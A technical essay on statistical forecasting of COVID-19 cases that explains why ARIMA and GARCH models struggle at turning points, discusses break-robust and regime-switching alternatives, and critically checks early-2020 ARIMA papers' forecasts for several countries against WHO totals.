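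## Why sudden changes in transmission defeat ARIMA, and what GARCH can add

Papers on COVID-19 forecasting use "volatility" for two different things. One is a change in the epidemic's direction, as when a lockdown turned growth into decline or a new variant did the opposite. The other is an increase in the random errors around the forecast. The first belongs in a model's mean equation, because a lockdown changes the growth rate. GARCH addresses the second, because it describes the size of the errors. If a model keeps forecasting 10% growth while cases fall, its mean is wrong, and a better estimate of its error variance does not correct that.

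The growth rate of an epidemic and the noise in its case counts can change independently. A laboratory backlog can make the counts erratic while the epidemic grows as steadily as before, and a lockdown can lower the growth rate without making the counts noisier.

### A turning point in numbers

If the series that grew by 10% a day to 146.4 cases on day 5 then falls by 5% a day from day 6, the forecasts made on day 5 are the same as in the growth example, because they use the same data.

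| Forecast from day 5 | 7 days ahead | Error | 14 days ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0), the naive forecast | 146 | 44 | 146 | 75 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) on raw counts | 240 | 137 | 333 | 261 |
| Logged random walk with drift | 285 | 183 | 556 | 485 |
| Outcome if cases fall by 5% a day | 102 | | 71 | |

The logged model, which was exactly right when growth continued, is now the worst of the three, and the naive forecast has gone from worst to best. The ranking of the models can therefore depend on whether the test period contains a turning point.

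No method that uses only the counts up to day 5 could have been right in both cases, because the outcome a week later is 285 in one and 102 in the other. A forecast halfway between would miss by about 92 either way. To do better, a forecaster needs other information, such as the date of a lockdown and an estimate of its effect.

The extrapolations could become absurd. *Modeling the dynamics of the COVID-19 population in Australia* estimates that, before the government's restrictions, Australian cases were on course to equal the country's population by 24 April 2020. It dates the main break in new cases to 27 March, a week after the lockdown restrictions began.

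The models differ more in their next forecasts. On day 6 the count is 139.1. ARIMA(0,2,0) repeats the latest change, a fall of 7.3 cases, and forecasts 88 cases a week later, close to the true 97. The logged random walk with drift uses the average of all five growth rates so far, which is still positive, so it forecasts 221 for the same day. Its drift turns negative only on the eighth day of decline.

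An autoregressive term on the growth rate can make forecasts worse, because it treats a decline in cases as a temporary departure from average growth. Suppose the average growth rate is 9.5 points (a point is 0.01 in the growth rate, roughly 1%) and the model closes half of any gap from that average each day. After a day at −5.1 points, it forecasts growth of 2.2 points for the next day and 5.9 for the day after.

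The Oxford econometricians Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry, who published COVID-19 forecasts from March 2020, regard such shifts as the usual cause of forecast failure. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), they argue that most models' forecasts return to a built-in equilibrium, which is wrong after a shift. They accept that an unforeseen shift will cause a large error, but think forecasters can avoid repeating that error once the shift has shown up in the data.

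Forecast errors can repeat for months. *Forecasting upper respiratory tract infection burden using high-dimensional time series data* found that its forecasts were too high for about 15 weeks in early 2020, at every horizon from one to eight weeks. The same models had been far more accurate on average before the pandemic. The paper's suggested causes include public health restrictions and changes in how readily people sought care.

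### Reporting delay

In the example, the count falls on the first day of the decline. Real counts fall later, because a person infected today appears in the data only after falling ill, getting tested and receiving the result.

Suppose infections grow by 10% a day until day 0, then fall by 5% a day. If each case enters the record four to ten days after infection, with every delay equally likely, the reported series behaves as follows.

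| Days since infections peaked | Change in infections | Change in reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5% | +10% |
| 5 | −5% | +7.2% |
| 6 | −5% | +4.9% |
| 7 | −5% | +2.9% |
| 8 | −5% | +1.0% |
| 9 | −5% | −0.8% |
| 10 | −5% | −2.8% |
| 11 | −5% | −5.0% |

Reported cases do not show the change for four days. They peak on day 8, when infections are already a third below their peak, and reach the new rate of decline on day 11. Because the delays vary, the sharp break in infections becomes a gradual slowdown in the counts, which is harder to distinguish from noise. A centred seven-day average would add another three days of delay.

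Errors in the records can look like breaks too. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, describe a well-known British example. An obsolete spreadsheet format left almost 16,000 cases unreported between 25 September and 2 October 2020, and the authorities added them back on 3 and 4 October. Estimates of transmission based on the counts fell and then rose steeply. They suggest that this may have hidden a real increase just as the second wave was taking hold. Waiting to confirm each sudden change helps a forecaster avoid following such errors, but it delays the response when transmission really does change.

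### What GARCH does at the turn

Now add GARCH(1,1) to a model that forecasts constant growth of 9.5 points a day. Let the variance equation be

$$h_{t+1} = 0.00009 + 0.2\,\varepsilon_t^2 + 0.7\,h_t.$$

The long-run variance is $0.00009/(1-0.2-0.7) = 0.0009$, so in normal times the daily growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.03, or 3 points. When cases start to fall by 5% a day, the growth rate drops to −5.1 points, a shock of about 15. The variance for the next day is

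$$0.00009 + 0.2 \times 0.15^2 + 0.7 \times 0.0009 = 0.00522,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. If the analyst leaves the mean equation as it is, the same shock recurs every day.

| Day of decline | Central forecast | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 to 15.4 | −5.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.2 | −4.6 to 23.7 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | −8.3 to 27.3 | −5.1 |
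| 4 | 9.5 | 10.2 | −10.4 to 29.5 | −5.1 |

All figures are in points. The first day's interval does not help, because the variance responds to a shock only after it has happened. On the second day the interval is more than twice as wide but still narrowly misses the actual growth rate. From the third day it contains the actual rate, but coverage looks better only because the model now treats a persistent error in its mean as noise. The error is persistent because every outcome lies on the same side of the forecast. By the fourth day the interval also includes growth of nearly 30 points, which nothing in the data suggests.

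GARCH's wider interval does little to improve the week-ahead forecast of case numbers. Growth of 10% a day from the 139 cases on the first day of decline gives a forecast of 271 a week later. With a constant standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about 232 to 317. GARCH widens it to roughly 194 to 378, but the outcome, 97, is still below the interval.

GARCH is more useful when something else has corrected the mean. After a single shock, the expected variance moves a tenth of the way back to its long-run value each day, so about half of the extra variance remains after a week. Wider intervals are reasonable in the days after a lockdown, when the new growth rate is uncertain, and after a burst of erratic reporting, even when transmission has not changed.

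### How GARCH can still change the central forecast

With the mean coefficients fixed, the variance equation does not move the central forecast. But analysts usually estimate both equations together, and the variances then affect the estimates. Assuming normal errors, the software maximises

$$\ln L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t\left(\ln h_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{h_t}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

This divides each squared error by that day's variance, so an error on a volatile day counts for less. If the variances are known, the estimate of a constant growth rate is the weighted average

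$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_t r_t/h_t}{\sum_t 1/h_t}.$$

Such weighting helps if the volatile days are the uninformative ones. In the first weeks of an epidemic, for example, counts are tiny and testing is haphazard, but an ordinary average would weight those weeks the same as later, better data.

After a break, the same weighting can slow the model down. Take the four growth rates of 9.5 points from the original series and the first three days of decline at −5.1. Their ordinary average is 3.2 points. With the variances from the table, the second and third days of decline receive about a sixth and a ninth of the weight of a normal day, and the average is 6.0. These are the days that carry the news about the new growth rate. (In a full estimation the variances would change along with the mean, so the exact figures would differ.)

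The variance also matters if the forecaster wants the mean number of cases instead of the median. If the model uses logged counts and has normal errors, the mean is $e^{v/2}$ times the median, where $v$ is the variance of the forecast error. In the week-ahead example, this raises the forecast from 271 to 275, slightly further from the actual count of 97. A variant, GARCH-in-mean, includes the conditional variance as a predictor in the mean equation. But high volatility can accompany a rise in cases as easily as a fall, so there is no obvious reason to expect this term to identify turning points.

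### Other causes of unequal variance

GARCH assumes that a large error today, in either direction, makes a large error tomorrow more likely. Unequal errors in a case series are not in themselves evidence for GARCH, because case counts have at least three other features that can produce a similar pattern.

The simplest reason for the size of the errors to change is that the number of cases changes. If cases occurred independently, a day with 100 expected cases would have a standard deviation of 10, and a day with 10,000 expected cases would have one of 100. The errors in raw counts would therefore become ten times larger as a wave rose between those levels, and shrink again as it passed. In a GARCH model, this would appear as a long period of high volatility, even though it came only from the number of cases.

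Taking logarithms helps even out the variance, particularly when errors are roughly proportional to the count. Doornik and colleagues could not use logarithms for daily deaths in the European Union, because a correction to the Spanish data had produced a large negative count, and the variance of the residuals was noticeably less even than with logs. But logs can overcorrect. If cases are independent, the standard deviation is 10% of a count of 100 but 1% of a count of 10,000, so the logged series is noisiest when the epidemic is small. Models designed for counts make the variance depend directly on the expected number of cases.

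Weekday reporting patterns cause large forecast errors on the same days each week. In the GARCH example, a 20% dip on a Monday raises Tuesday's standard deviation to 10.3 points, and Tuesday's rebound is another large shock. GARCH(1,1) has no weekday term, so much of the extra variance has gone by the following Monday, and the forecast misses the next dip too. A weekday term in the mean equation would remove the error, whereas GARCH only widens the forecast interval.

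Doornik and colleagues show how omitting such a term can bias forecasts. Their example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, which forecast Brazilian deaths in September and October 2020 without accounting for the weekly pattern. Forecasts that began on a Monday started from the weekly low and were consistently too low, while those that began on a Thursday were too high.

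Breaks create the most misleading pattern of the three. In GARCH(1,1), the sum $\alpha+\beta$ measures persistence, or how slowly the variance returns to normal. In *Persistence in Variance, Structural Change, and the GARCH Model*, Lamoureux and Lastrapes (1990) examined whether ignoring structural shifts makes volatility look more persistent than it is. They found that the sum is sensitive to such shifts in both daily stock returns and simulations.

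A break in the mean can have a similar effect. Suppose cases grow by 9.5 points a day for 40 days and then shrink by 5.1 points a day for 20, with no noise. A model with a single growth rate estimates the average, 4.6 points, which leaves residuals of +4.9 points on each of the first 40 days and −9.7 on each of the last 20. The squared residuals are four times larger in the second period, so the series seems to become more volatile, even though the only change was a single shift in the growth rate.

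Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, used simulated data to study breaks in the mean. In one experiment, the true $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the true $\beta$ was 0.4, so the true persistence, $\alpha + \beta$, was 0.6. Without a break, the estimates of persistence were almost unbiased on average. With larger breaks, the average estimate rose rapidly towards 1.

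They also collected published estimates of persistence for daily financial data, which rise with the length of the sample. One study with 358 observations found a persistence of 0.73, another with 750 found 0.83, and a set of exchange-rate estimates with 1,245 ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. The time span covered seems to matter more than the number of observations. About 3,000 hourly observations gave only 0.4 to 0.7, while about 500 monthly ones gave more than 0.9. This fits an explanation that Francis Diebold suggested in 1986, that a longer period is more likely to contain a change of regime.

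De Oliveira, Binner and colleagues (2021), in *Using GAM functions and Markov-Switching models in an evaluation framework*, used this result to test for breaks in COVID-19 data. They fitted smooth curves to cumulative cases and deaths, then fitted GARCH(1,1) to the residuals. The sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was 1 for both US cases (0.329 + 0.671) and deaths, which the paper takes as confirmation of a structural break.

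A neglected break can push the sum towards 1, but a sum near 1 does not prove that a break was neglected. A truly persistent variance can have the same effect, as can errors that grow and shrink with the size of a wave. A sum of exactly 1 may also just be the upper limit that the software allows.

De Oliveira and colleagues then fitted models that switch between a low-variance and a high-variance regime. For US cases, the high-variance periods ran from 8 November 2020 to 16 February 2021 and again from 17 July 2021. They link high variance to weaker public commitment to precautions. But the first period covers the winter wave, when counts were highest, and larger counts alone would give larger residuals. They applied their methods to 189 countries and judged the models by how well they fitted the data, without forecasting any held-out observations.

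### Shorter windows and intervention terms

To forecast better after a turn, a model needs a new growth rate, and the easiest way to get one is to discard old data. If cases grow 10% a day for 28 days and then fall 5% a day, a random walk with drift fitted to all the logged counts estimates a negative growth rate only from the 53rd day of the decline. Fitted to just the last seven days, it estimates a negative rate from the fifth day and the correct rate from the seventh.

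A shorter window gives a noisier estimate. With a daily standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the average growth rate is 0.6 points over 28 days and 1.1 over seven. In a week-ahead forecast, that is an error of about 4% and 8% of the case count, respectively. The extra noise seems a small drawback when the trend turns, but an unnecessary one in a long stable phase. The forecaster has to choose the window without knowing whether a turn is coming.

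A less drastic alternative is to let the coefficients change gradually. Harvey and Kattuman's growth models do this with the slope. *Global short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases* (Oliveira and Moral, 2021) does it with the autoregressive coefficient, and describes its forecasts as highly accurate up to seven days ahead. A drifting coefficient gives recent data more influence, but the model still takes several days to adjust to a sudden break.

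Intervention terms use the one thing a forecaster may know in advance, which is the date of a new policy. The model becomes

$$r_t = \mu + \delta D_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the policy takes effect and 1 afterwards. The coefficient $\delta$ is the change in the growth rate, −14.7 points in the example. The difficulty is that only data from after the break can determine $\delta$. On the day of a lockdown, the model knows that something will change and has no estimate of how much.

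Castle and colleagues had this problem when forecasting monthly UK unemployment, where the policy was a lockdown with state support for wages. They added a term to their model for March, April and May 2020. With data up to March, the term was estimated from a single observation and was too imprecise to improve the April forecast. It became highly significant once the April figure was available.

For daily cases the wait is shorter, but it adds to the reporting delay. If the daily noise is 10 points, which is plausible for counts with a weekly pattern, the estimate of $\delta$ has a standard error of at least 10 points after one day and about 4 after a week. A forecaster could instead use an estimate of $\delta$ from a country that locked down earlier. The forecast would then be ready in time, but it would assume that the same policy has the same effect in both countries.

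### Regime switching

A regime-switching model allows the growth rate to alternate between two or more values. In the standard version, a Markov-switching model, the probability of tomorrow's regime depends only on today's. The analyst never observes the regime, so its probability has to be calculated from the data.

Suppose the two regimes are growth of 9.5 points and decline of 5.1, with a 95% chance each day of staying in the current one. Cases have been growing, and then the growth rate falls to −5.1. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, one day is enough to identify the change, because that rate would be nearly impossible in the growth regime. If the standard deviation is 10 points, and the growth regime was certain before the fall, the probability of the declining regime is 13% after one day at −5.1, 38% after two and 65% after three.

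So the model can respond to a turn within days and, unlike a model fitted to a short window, can then apply the new growth rate at once. But that rate has to be estimated from earlier data. In the first wave, no country had a previous decline of its own to estimate it from, and a new variant may grow faster than any earlier wave. The model also does not predict when the switch will come. With a 5% chance of switching each day, its next-day forecast during growth is 8.8 points, only slightly lower than the 9.5 points from a model with one regime.

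*Modeling COVID-19 Infection Rates by Regime-Switching Unobserved Components Models* (Haimerl and Hartl, 2023) applied the idea to the trend in infections and estimated the probability, for each day, that infections were in an upward or a downward regime. These probabilities are useful for monitoring an epidemic, but they do not by themselves forecast the following week's infections.

In *Regime-aware causal Bayesian forecasting for non-stationary time series*, Mossop and Choudhury (2026) used Ontario data from 2020 to predict daily cases one day ahead over the last 50 days of the series. Their benchmark, a vector autoregression that predicts several series from one another's past values, had a mean absolute error of 115.9 cases. The Markov-switching version was worse, at 125.9. Their own method, which divides the past into regimes with different causal links between the series, was best,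 at 98.6.

In the same paper's simulations, where the data alternated between two regimes, regime switching clearly beat the ordinary autoregression on two of the three systems and matched it on the third. The Ontario data may have suited regime switching less.

Even the better result is weak evidence about turning points. The new method placed the only change of regime on 10 July and assigned the entire test period to the regime that began then, so the forecasts never tested whether it could detect a switch. Some of its advantage may come from ignoring the spring data, which a short estimation window would also have done. The paper's description of its data is also inconsistent. The paper gives November 2020 as the end of the series, but its summary statistics include up to 10.5 million fully vaccinated people, and Ontario had not begun to vaccinate by then.

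Castle and colleagues warn that apparent regime switching can be an artefact of a few unmodelled shifts, much as breaks can look like persistent volatility. Two waves provide very little evidence that a third will resemble them.

### Break-robust forecasts

Castle, Doornik and Hendry design their forecasts to recover quickly after a break, without trying to predict or classify breaks. *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2022) describes the forecasts as extrapolations made without assumptions about how the virus spreads or whether preventive policies work.

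The method starts from the logarithm of cumulative cases. Within a short moving window, an algorithm tests many straight-line segments that begin or end on different dates and keeps only the highly significant ones. Averaging over overlapping windows gives a trend that can bend sharply. A separate component tracks the weekly pattern and carries the latest week's pattern forward.

A procedure called Cardt then extends the trend by averaging three simple forecasts:

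- one from recent growth rates, after reducing the influence of unusually large values;
- one from an autoregression, which switches to differenced data if the series shows little tendency to return to a mean;
- one that halves the estimated trend and adds a moving-average correction for recent errors.

Finally, the procedure adds the averaged forecasts to the data, fits a more complex autoregression to the extended series, and uses the fitted values as the final forecasts. Differencing keeps an outdated average from pulling the forecast back, and damping the trend limits the error when the latest observations are misleading.

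Castle and colleagues' forecasts of Italian deaths in March 2020 adapted quickly to a sudden change, as intended. With data up to 5 March, they forecast deaths for the following week with an 80% interval. Within two days, actual deaths were far above the interval because growth had suddenly accelerated. The forecast made a day later was already close to the path that deaths then took. The team also published an average of forecasts from the last four starting dates, which adapted more slowly. A gap between this average and the newest forecast signalled that the trend had recently changed.

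A downward turn was harder to forecast. In an early draft, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, noted that their method was still forecasting too many cases for China, where the first wave was over. They expected the same to happen elsewhere when growth slowed, because the forecast would still include some of the trend needed to capture exponential growth. They therefore switched to a version based on more recent data once the daily numbers stopped rising, and developed another method that used scenarios based on China's experience.

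The draft also compared weekly forecasts of deaths with those of an epidemiological team at Imperial College London, using mean absolute errors across countries.

| Week ending | Imperial College | Castle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 April 2020 | 1,072 | 629 |
| 11 April | 1,912 | 661 |
| 18 April | 372 | 372 |
| 25 April | 946 | 950 |

The large advantage disappeared in the last two weeks, when daily deaths had begun to fall in most of the countries. Both teams overstated their certainty. Imperial's 95% intervals contained 65% of the outcomes, and the 80% intervals in the draft contained 60%.

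Later forecasts of cases were respectable but not outstanding. Castle and colleagues compared their forecasts for the United Kingdom between late April and late October 2020 with those of Los Alamos, whose model combines a simplified epidemic model with a statistical model of the infection rate. Seven days ahead, both had a mean absolute percentage error of 2.0%, measured against cumulative cases, which makes any error look small. Castle and colleagues' 80% intervals contained 80% of the outcomes, as intended.

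In six Latin American countries, Doornik and colleagues found a median error of 1.0% of cumulative cases a week ahead, against 1.2% for Los Alamos. Los Alamos did better one day ahead. Across US states from August 2020 to the start of January 2021, the Oxford forecasts of cases ranked 19th of 29 models. Their median error was 1.34%, against 0.94% for an ensemble that combined many teams' forecasts. The comparison may have understated the other models' errors, because their forecast weekly increases were added to an up-to-date total that may not have been available when the forecasts were made. The Oxford forecasts of deaths ranked higher, fourth of 16 in May and June and 11th of 30 in the later period.

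For US cases, outcomes fell below the 80% interval 7.6% of the time and above it 26.7% of the time, compared with a target of 10% on each side. A method that dampens trends is likely to fall behind when growth keeps accelerating, and US cases rose steeply that autumn.

Rapid adaptation also made the forecasts vulnerable to bad data. In June 2020, Chile revised its case total upwards but did not at first revise the earlier figures. The jump looked like a surge in new infections, and the forecasts for mid-June rose sharply with it. Adjusting quickly was an advantage, however, when Britain removed about 30,000 duplicate cases from its records on 2 July.

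The Oxford team's regular forecasts looked no more than seven days ahead. *Feasibility of very short-term forecast models for COVID-19 hospital-based surveillance* defends similarly short horizons of one or two weeks, arguing that statistical models can only project what happens if present conditions do not change. Doornik and colleagues found that months-long forecasts by other groups often missed the outcomes by wide margins. The forecast intervals gave little indication of such large errors, because few measures of forecast uncertainty allow for unpredictable changes.

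## The ARIMA studies of early 2020 and what became of their forecasts

ARIMA forecasts of COVID-19 were in print before the end of February 2020. In *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues (2020) used 22 days of case totals, collected by Johns Hopkins University from 20 January to 10 February, to forecast the next two days. They fitted one model to cumulative cases and another to daily new cases. Their 95% intervals are in brackets below.

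| Series | 11 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cases | 43,600 (42,348 to 44,852) | 45,151 (42,085 to 48,218) |
| Daily new cases | 2,071 (1,305 to 2,836) | 2,418 (1,534 to 3,303) |

The two rows are inconsistent. Daily new cases are the change in the running total, but the cumulative forecasts rise by 1,552 between 11 and 12 February, while the daily model forecasts 2,418 new cases for 12 February. The intervals for 11 February also differ, extending 1,252 cases either side of the cumulative forecast and 765 either side of the daily one. They should be equally wide, because the total for 10 February was already known, so any error in the next day's total is the same number of cases as the error in that day's new cases.

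The choice of model seems to be part of the trouble. The paper's text gives ARIMA(1,0,4) for total cases and ARIMA(1,0,3) for daily cases, but its summary table lists ARIMA(1,2,0) and ARIMA(1,0,4). The middle zero in ARIMA(1,0,4) means that the series is not differenced, so the model treats the running total of a growing epidemic as stationary and expects it to return to a fixed mean. ARIMA(1,0,4) also has seven parameters to estimate from 22 observations, counting a constant and the error variance.

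Benvenuto and colleagues wrote that the spread seemed to be slightly decreasing, and that the number of cases should reach a plateau if the virus did not develop new mutations. But their daily forecasts rise. Forecasts from a model without differencing also level off eventually whatever the epidemic is doing, so a plateau in them is poor evidence of a plateau in cases. Benvenuto and colleagues recommended the method to health institutions as a way to make reliable daily forecasts, but reported no test on held-out data.

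### An untested claim of superiority

In May 2020, Singh, Rani and colleagues claimed in *Prediction of the COVID-19 Pandemic for the Top 15 Affected Countries* that ARIMA is better than regression and exponential methods. They took cumulative cases, deaths and recoveries from the website Worldometer, starting on 21 January, and forecast all three from 24 April to 7 July.

Singh and colleagues claim in the methods part of their abstract that ARIMA gives a weight to past values and past errors to correct its prediction, "so it is better than other basic regression and exponential methods". The introduction adds that those other methods use all past values. The paper reports no experiment to support the claim. Singh and colleagues mention that they used four models, and refer to a logistic growth model among others, but they present forecasts only from ARIMA and give no error for a regression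 or exponential method on any country.

The argument fails even in theory. Exponential smoothing also adjusts its forecasts after each error, and its simplest form is an ARIMA model. ARIMA does not ignore older data either, since the analyst estimates its coefficients from the whole series. The paper's printed formula for the moving-average part is also wrong. It multiplies the $\theta$ coefficients by past counts instead of past errors, which leaves out the correction that is supposed to make ARIMA superior.

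### What an AIC of 20 means

Singh and colleagues validated their model with AIC, which scores a model on its likelihood, with a penalty for each parameter. They report values of about 20 for cases, 14 for deaths and 16 for recoveries, and call these acceptable. But AIC only ranks models of the same data, so a single value can't show whether a model is acceptable or how large its forecast errors are.

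The AIC depends on the units of the data. Recording the same totals in thousands would leave every forecast unchanged but lower the AIC by $2\ln 1{,}000 = 13.8$ for each observation, or about 1,300 over the 94 daily changes between 21 January and 24 April.

One can also work backwards from the AIC to the error it implies. With normally distributed errors,

$$\mathrm{AIC} \approx n\left(\ln 2\pi\sigma^2 + 1\right) + 2k,$$

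where $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ the number of parameters and $\sigma$ the typical one-day error. Taking $n = 94$ and $k = 3$, an AIC of 20 could mean any of the following.

| What the analyst fitted | One-day error implied by an AIC of 20 |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.26 of a case |
| Natural logarithms of the counts | About a quarter of the running total |
| Raw counts, with AIC divided by the number of observations, as some software reports it | About 5,000 cases |

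An error of 0.26 cases is impossible for a country like the United States, which was adding 29,000 cases a day, and an error of a quarter of the total would be terrible. An error of 5,000 cases is believable for the United States but absurd for Switzerland, which was adding 228 a day. Singh and colleagues give one AIC for cases in all 15 countries and do not explain how they calculated it. The text also gives no values of $p$, $d$ and $q$ for any country, so readers cannot reproduce the forecasts from it.

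Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ARIMA "does not support any volatility or in-between changes in the prediction periods". This conflates changes in the error variance with changes in the growth rate, and GARCH could address only the changes in variance. Changes in the growth rate mattered far more over the 74 days they tried to forecast.

### The forecast that cases would double

Singh and colleagues published their country forecasts as charts and wrote that confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries would double by 7 July in every country except China, Switzerland and Germany.

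The World Health Organization (WHO) published the reported totals every day, so this is easy to check. The starting point comes from WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 24 April, and the outcome from its *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 7 July. The last column shows how long the total would have taken to double if new cases had stayed at their 24 April level.

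| Country | Total, 24 April | Total, 7 July | Multiple | Days to double at the 24 April pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 830,053 | 2,877,238 | 3.5 | 28 |
| Brazil | 45,757 | 1,603,055 | 35.0 | 17 |
| Russia | 68,622 | 694,230 | 10.1 | 12 |
| Italy | 189,973 | 241,819 | 1.3 | 72 |
| Spain | 213,024 | 251,789 | 1.2 | 46 |

If "double" means at least double, the forecast was right for the United States, Brazil and Russia and wrong for Italy and Spain. If it means roughly double, the forecast was wrong for all five. Brazil's total grew 35-fold, and it would have passed five times its starting value by 7 July even if daily cases had stopped growing on 24 April. Doubling in 74 days meant that Italy's new cases would stay at about 2,600 a day, but Italy reported 208 on 7 July.

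The forecast does better on the lenient reading when all 15 countries are counted, with ten correct answers. Cases also at least doubled in Iran (2.8 times), Canada (2.6), the United Kingdom (2.07) and Turkey (2.03). They did not double in Belgium (1.5), the Netherlands (1.4) or France (1.3), nor in the three countries that Singh and colleagues had excepted. A forecast that cases would double nowhere would have been right for eight countries.

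Two of the ten countries, the United Kingdom and Turkey, are close to the doubling threshold, and either could fall on the other side of it if WHO's totals were used, since they differ somewhat from Worldometer's. The British total for July also excludes about 30,000 duplicate cases that Britain had removed a few days earlier. Deaths at least doubled in the same seven countries where cases did, and in no others.

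The score makes the exceptions look better chosen than they were. Germany's total grew by 31%, more than Italy's or Spain's, though Singh and colleagues had expected the Italian and Spanish totals to double.

Their forecast looks much like a straight line. If each country's increase on 24 April had repeated every day for 74 days, the total would have doubled everywhere except China, Switzerland and Iran, which are nearly the same exceptions as in the forecast. An ARIMA model of cumulative cases with $d=2$ and no constant produces this kind of path. The path was too high for the western European countries where the first wave was ending and far too low for Brazil.

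One passage in the results is harder to interpret. It describes a steep rise that "might occur" between about 8 and 24 April, to some 190,000 cases in Germany and 180,000 in France. The model was estimated on data up to 24 April, so there was no reason to forecast that period. WHO's totals for 24 April were 150,383 in Germany and 119,583 in France. Different definitions of a case may explain part of the gap.

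### A comparison of seven models for India

Tandon, Ranjan and colleagues (2020), an Indian team, compared ARIMA with other methods in *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. They used the statistics package Minitab to fit seven models to India's cumulative cases up to 13 April, when the total was 10,453. They said in advance that the best model would be the one with the lowest value on every measure. The measures included the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is another name for MAE, and the mean squared deviation (MSD), which is the square of RMSE.

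| Model | MAPE | MAD | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,2,2) | 4.1 | 58.3 | 25,319.5 |
| Double exponential smoothing | 9.1 | 52.2 | 18,909.5 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 9.7 | 98.3 | 58,982.5 |
| Moving average | 10 | 141 | 103,715 |
| S-curve trend | 66 | 1,094 | 6,798,514 |
| Quadratic trend | 13,230 | 835 | 1,085,082 |
| Linear trend | 14,845 | 1,300 | 3,007,510 |

Tandon and colleagues wrote that ARIMA had the lowest value on all three error measures. It had the lowest MAPE, but double exponential smoothing (Minitab's name for Holt's method) had a MAD about 10% lower than ARIMA's and an MSD 25% lower, so no model was best by their own rule.

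ARIMA probably does better on MAPE because of how the Indian epidemic began. For more than a month, the country had only three recorded cases. An error of one case on such a day counts as 33%, while an error of 300 cases on 13 April counts as less than 3%. ARIMA's lead may therefore have come from February, when there were almost no new cases to forecast. Those weeks also explain the linear trend's MAPE of 14,845%, since a straight line that misses a total of three by 1,000 cases has an error of more than 33,000%.

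The result for squared error contradicts the text and is also odd. Holt's method corresponds to ARIMA(0,2,2), a special case of ARIMA(2,2,2), so the larger model should normally fit at least as closely. The paper's forecast interval for 14 April suggests a mistake, because it extends 237 cases either side of the forecast. That implies an error variance of about 14,700, well below the table's figure of 25,319.5 for ARIMA. The table's figure either is wrong or comes from a different calculation. ARIMA may have fitted best after all, though that would be little evidence that its forecasts were accurate.

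All the scores in the table are in-sample, and they compare different tasks. The ARIMA and smoothing models predict each day's total after seeing the previous day's, while the trend curves have to describe the whole series with two or three constants. Knowing the previous day's total is a large advantage with cumulative data, as the moving-average row illustrates. India's total rose from 1 on 30 January to 10,453 on 13 April, an average of 141 cases a day, so a forecast that repeated the previous day's total would have had a MAD of 141. The moving average has the same score, which suggests that Minitab was averaging over a single day. The three fitted curves had MADs at least six times as large.

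Two of the paper's diagnostic checks do not support its text either. One autoregressive coefficient has a p-value of 0.167, above the paper's threshold of 0.05, yet Tandon and colleagues call all the coefficients significant. The Ljung-Box test, which checks whether the residuals are correlated over time, has a p-value of 0.009 at lag 12, so some correlation remained, yet they wrote that the test found no problem at any lag. In the usual Box-Jenkins procedure, the analyst would then try another model.

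### The forecast for India

Tandon and colleagues used ARIMA(2,2,2) to forecast India's total case count for each day from 14 April to 3 May, the date to which the government had extended the lockdown. Their forecast becomes linear, although they describe the growth as exponential. The daily increase rises from 855 cases on 14 April to about 1,050 by 17 April, then settles at 1,044 for the rest of the period. Any ARIMA model with $d=2$ and no constant eventually produces a straight line like this.

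The forecast for 3 May was 30,990 cases, with a 95% interval from 24,252 to 37,728. On 24 April, WHO's total for India was 23,077, already 1,484 above the forecast for that day but inside the interval. However, WHO closed its count at 10:00 Central European Summer Time, so most of those cases belong to 23 April or earlier. The total was above the interval's upper limit for 23 April, which was 22,841.

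India added 1,684 cases in WHO's latest 24-hour count, 61% more than the model's constant 1,044 a day. If new cases had stayed at 1,684 a day, the total would have reached 38,233 on 3 May, just over the upper limit.

Tandon and colleagues expected new infections to begin declining after about 20 days if the government took stringent measures. On 7 July, WHO reported 22,252 new Indian cases in a day and a total of 719,665. The Tandon forecasts assumed that the pattern of spread would not change abnormally, but continued growth was enough to take India's case counts outside the forecast interval, even without an abnormal change.

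They also plotted the model's fitted values against the actual counts up to 13 April and took the close match as a sign of forecasting precision, although the model had been fitted to those same counts.

### How later papers repeated the claims

Cao and Liu (2021), in *COVID-19 Modeling*, reviewed the field against a background of some 22,000 modelling references. They report that Singh and colleagues "conclude" that ARIMA is better than regression and exponential models for prediction, although Singh and colleagues said this only in passing, in a methods paragraph. They also repeat the limitation about volatility. In the same paragraph they cite an actual comparison, on Brazilian data, in which other methods were the most suitable for short-term forecasts, but they do not mention the conflict.

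The review also lists "linear regression models such as ARIMA and GARCH" among popular methods and cites papers by Singh and Tandon for them, but neither paper fits a GARCH model. Singh and colleagues mention volatility only as something ARIMA cannot handle, and Tandon and colleagues assume a constant variance based on a plot of the residuals. Cao and Liu may have meant to cite the papers only for ARIMA.

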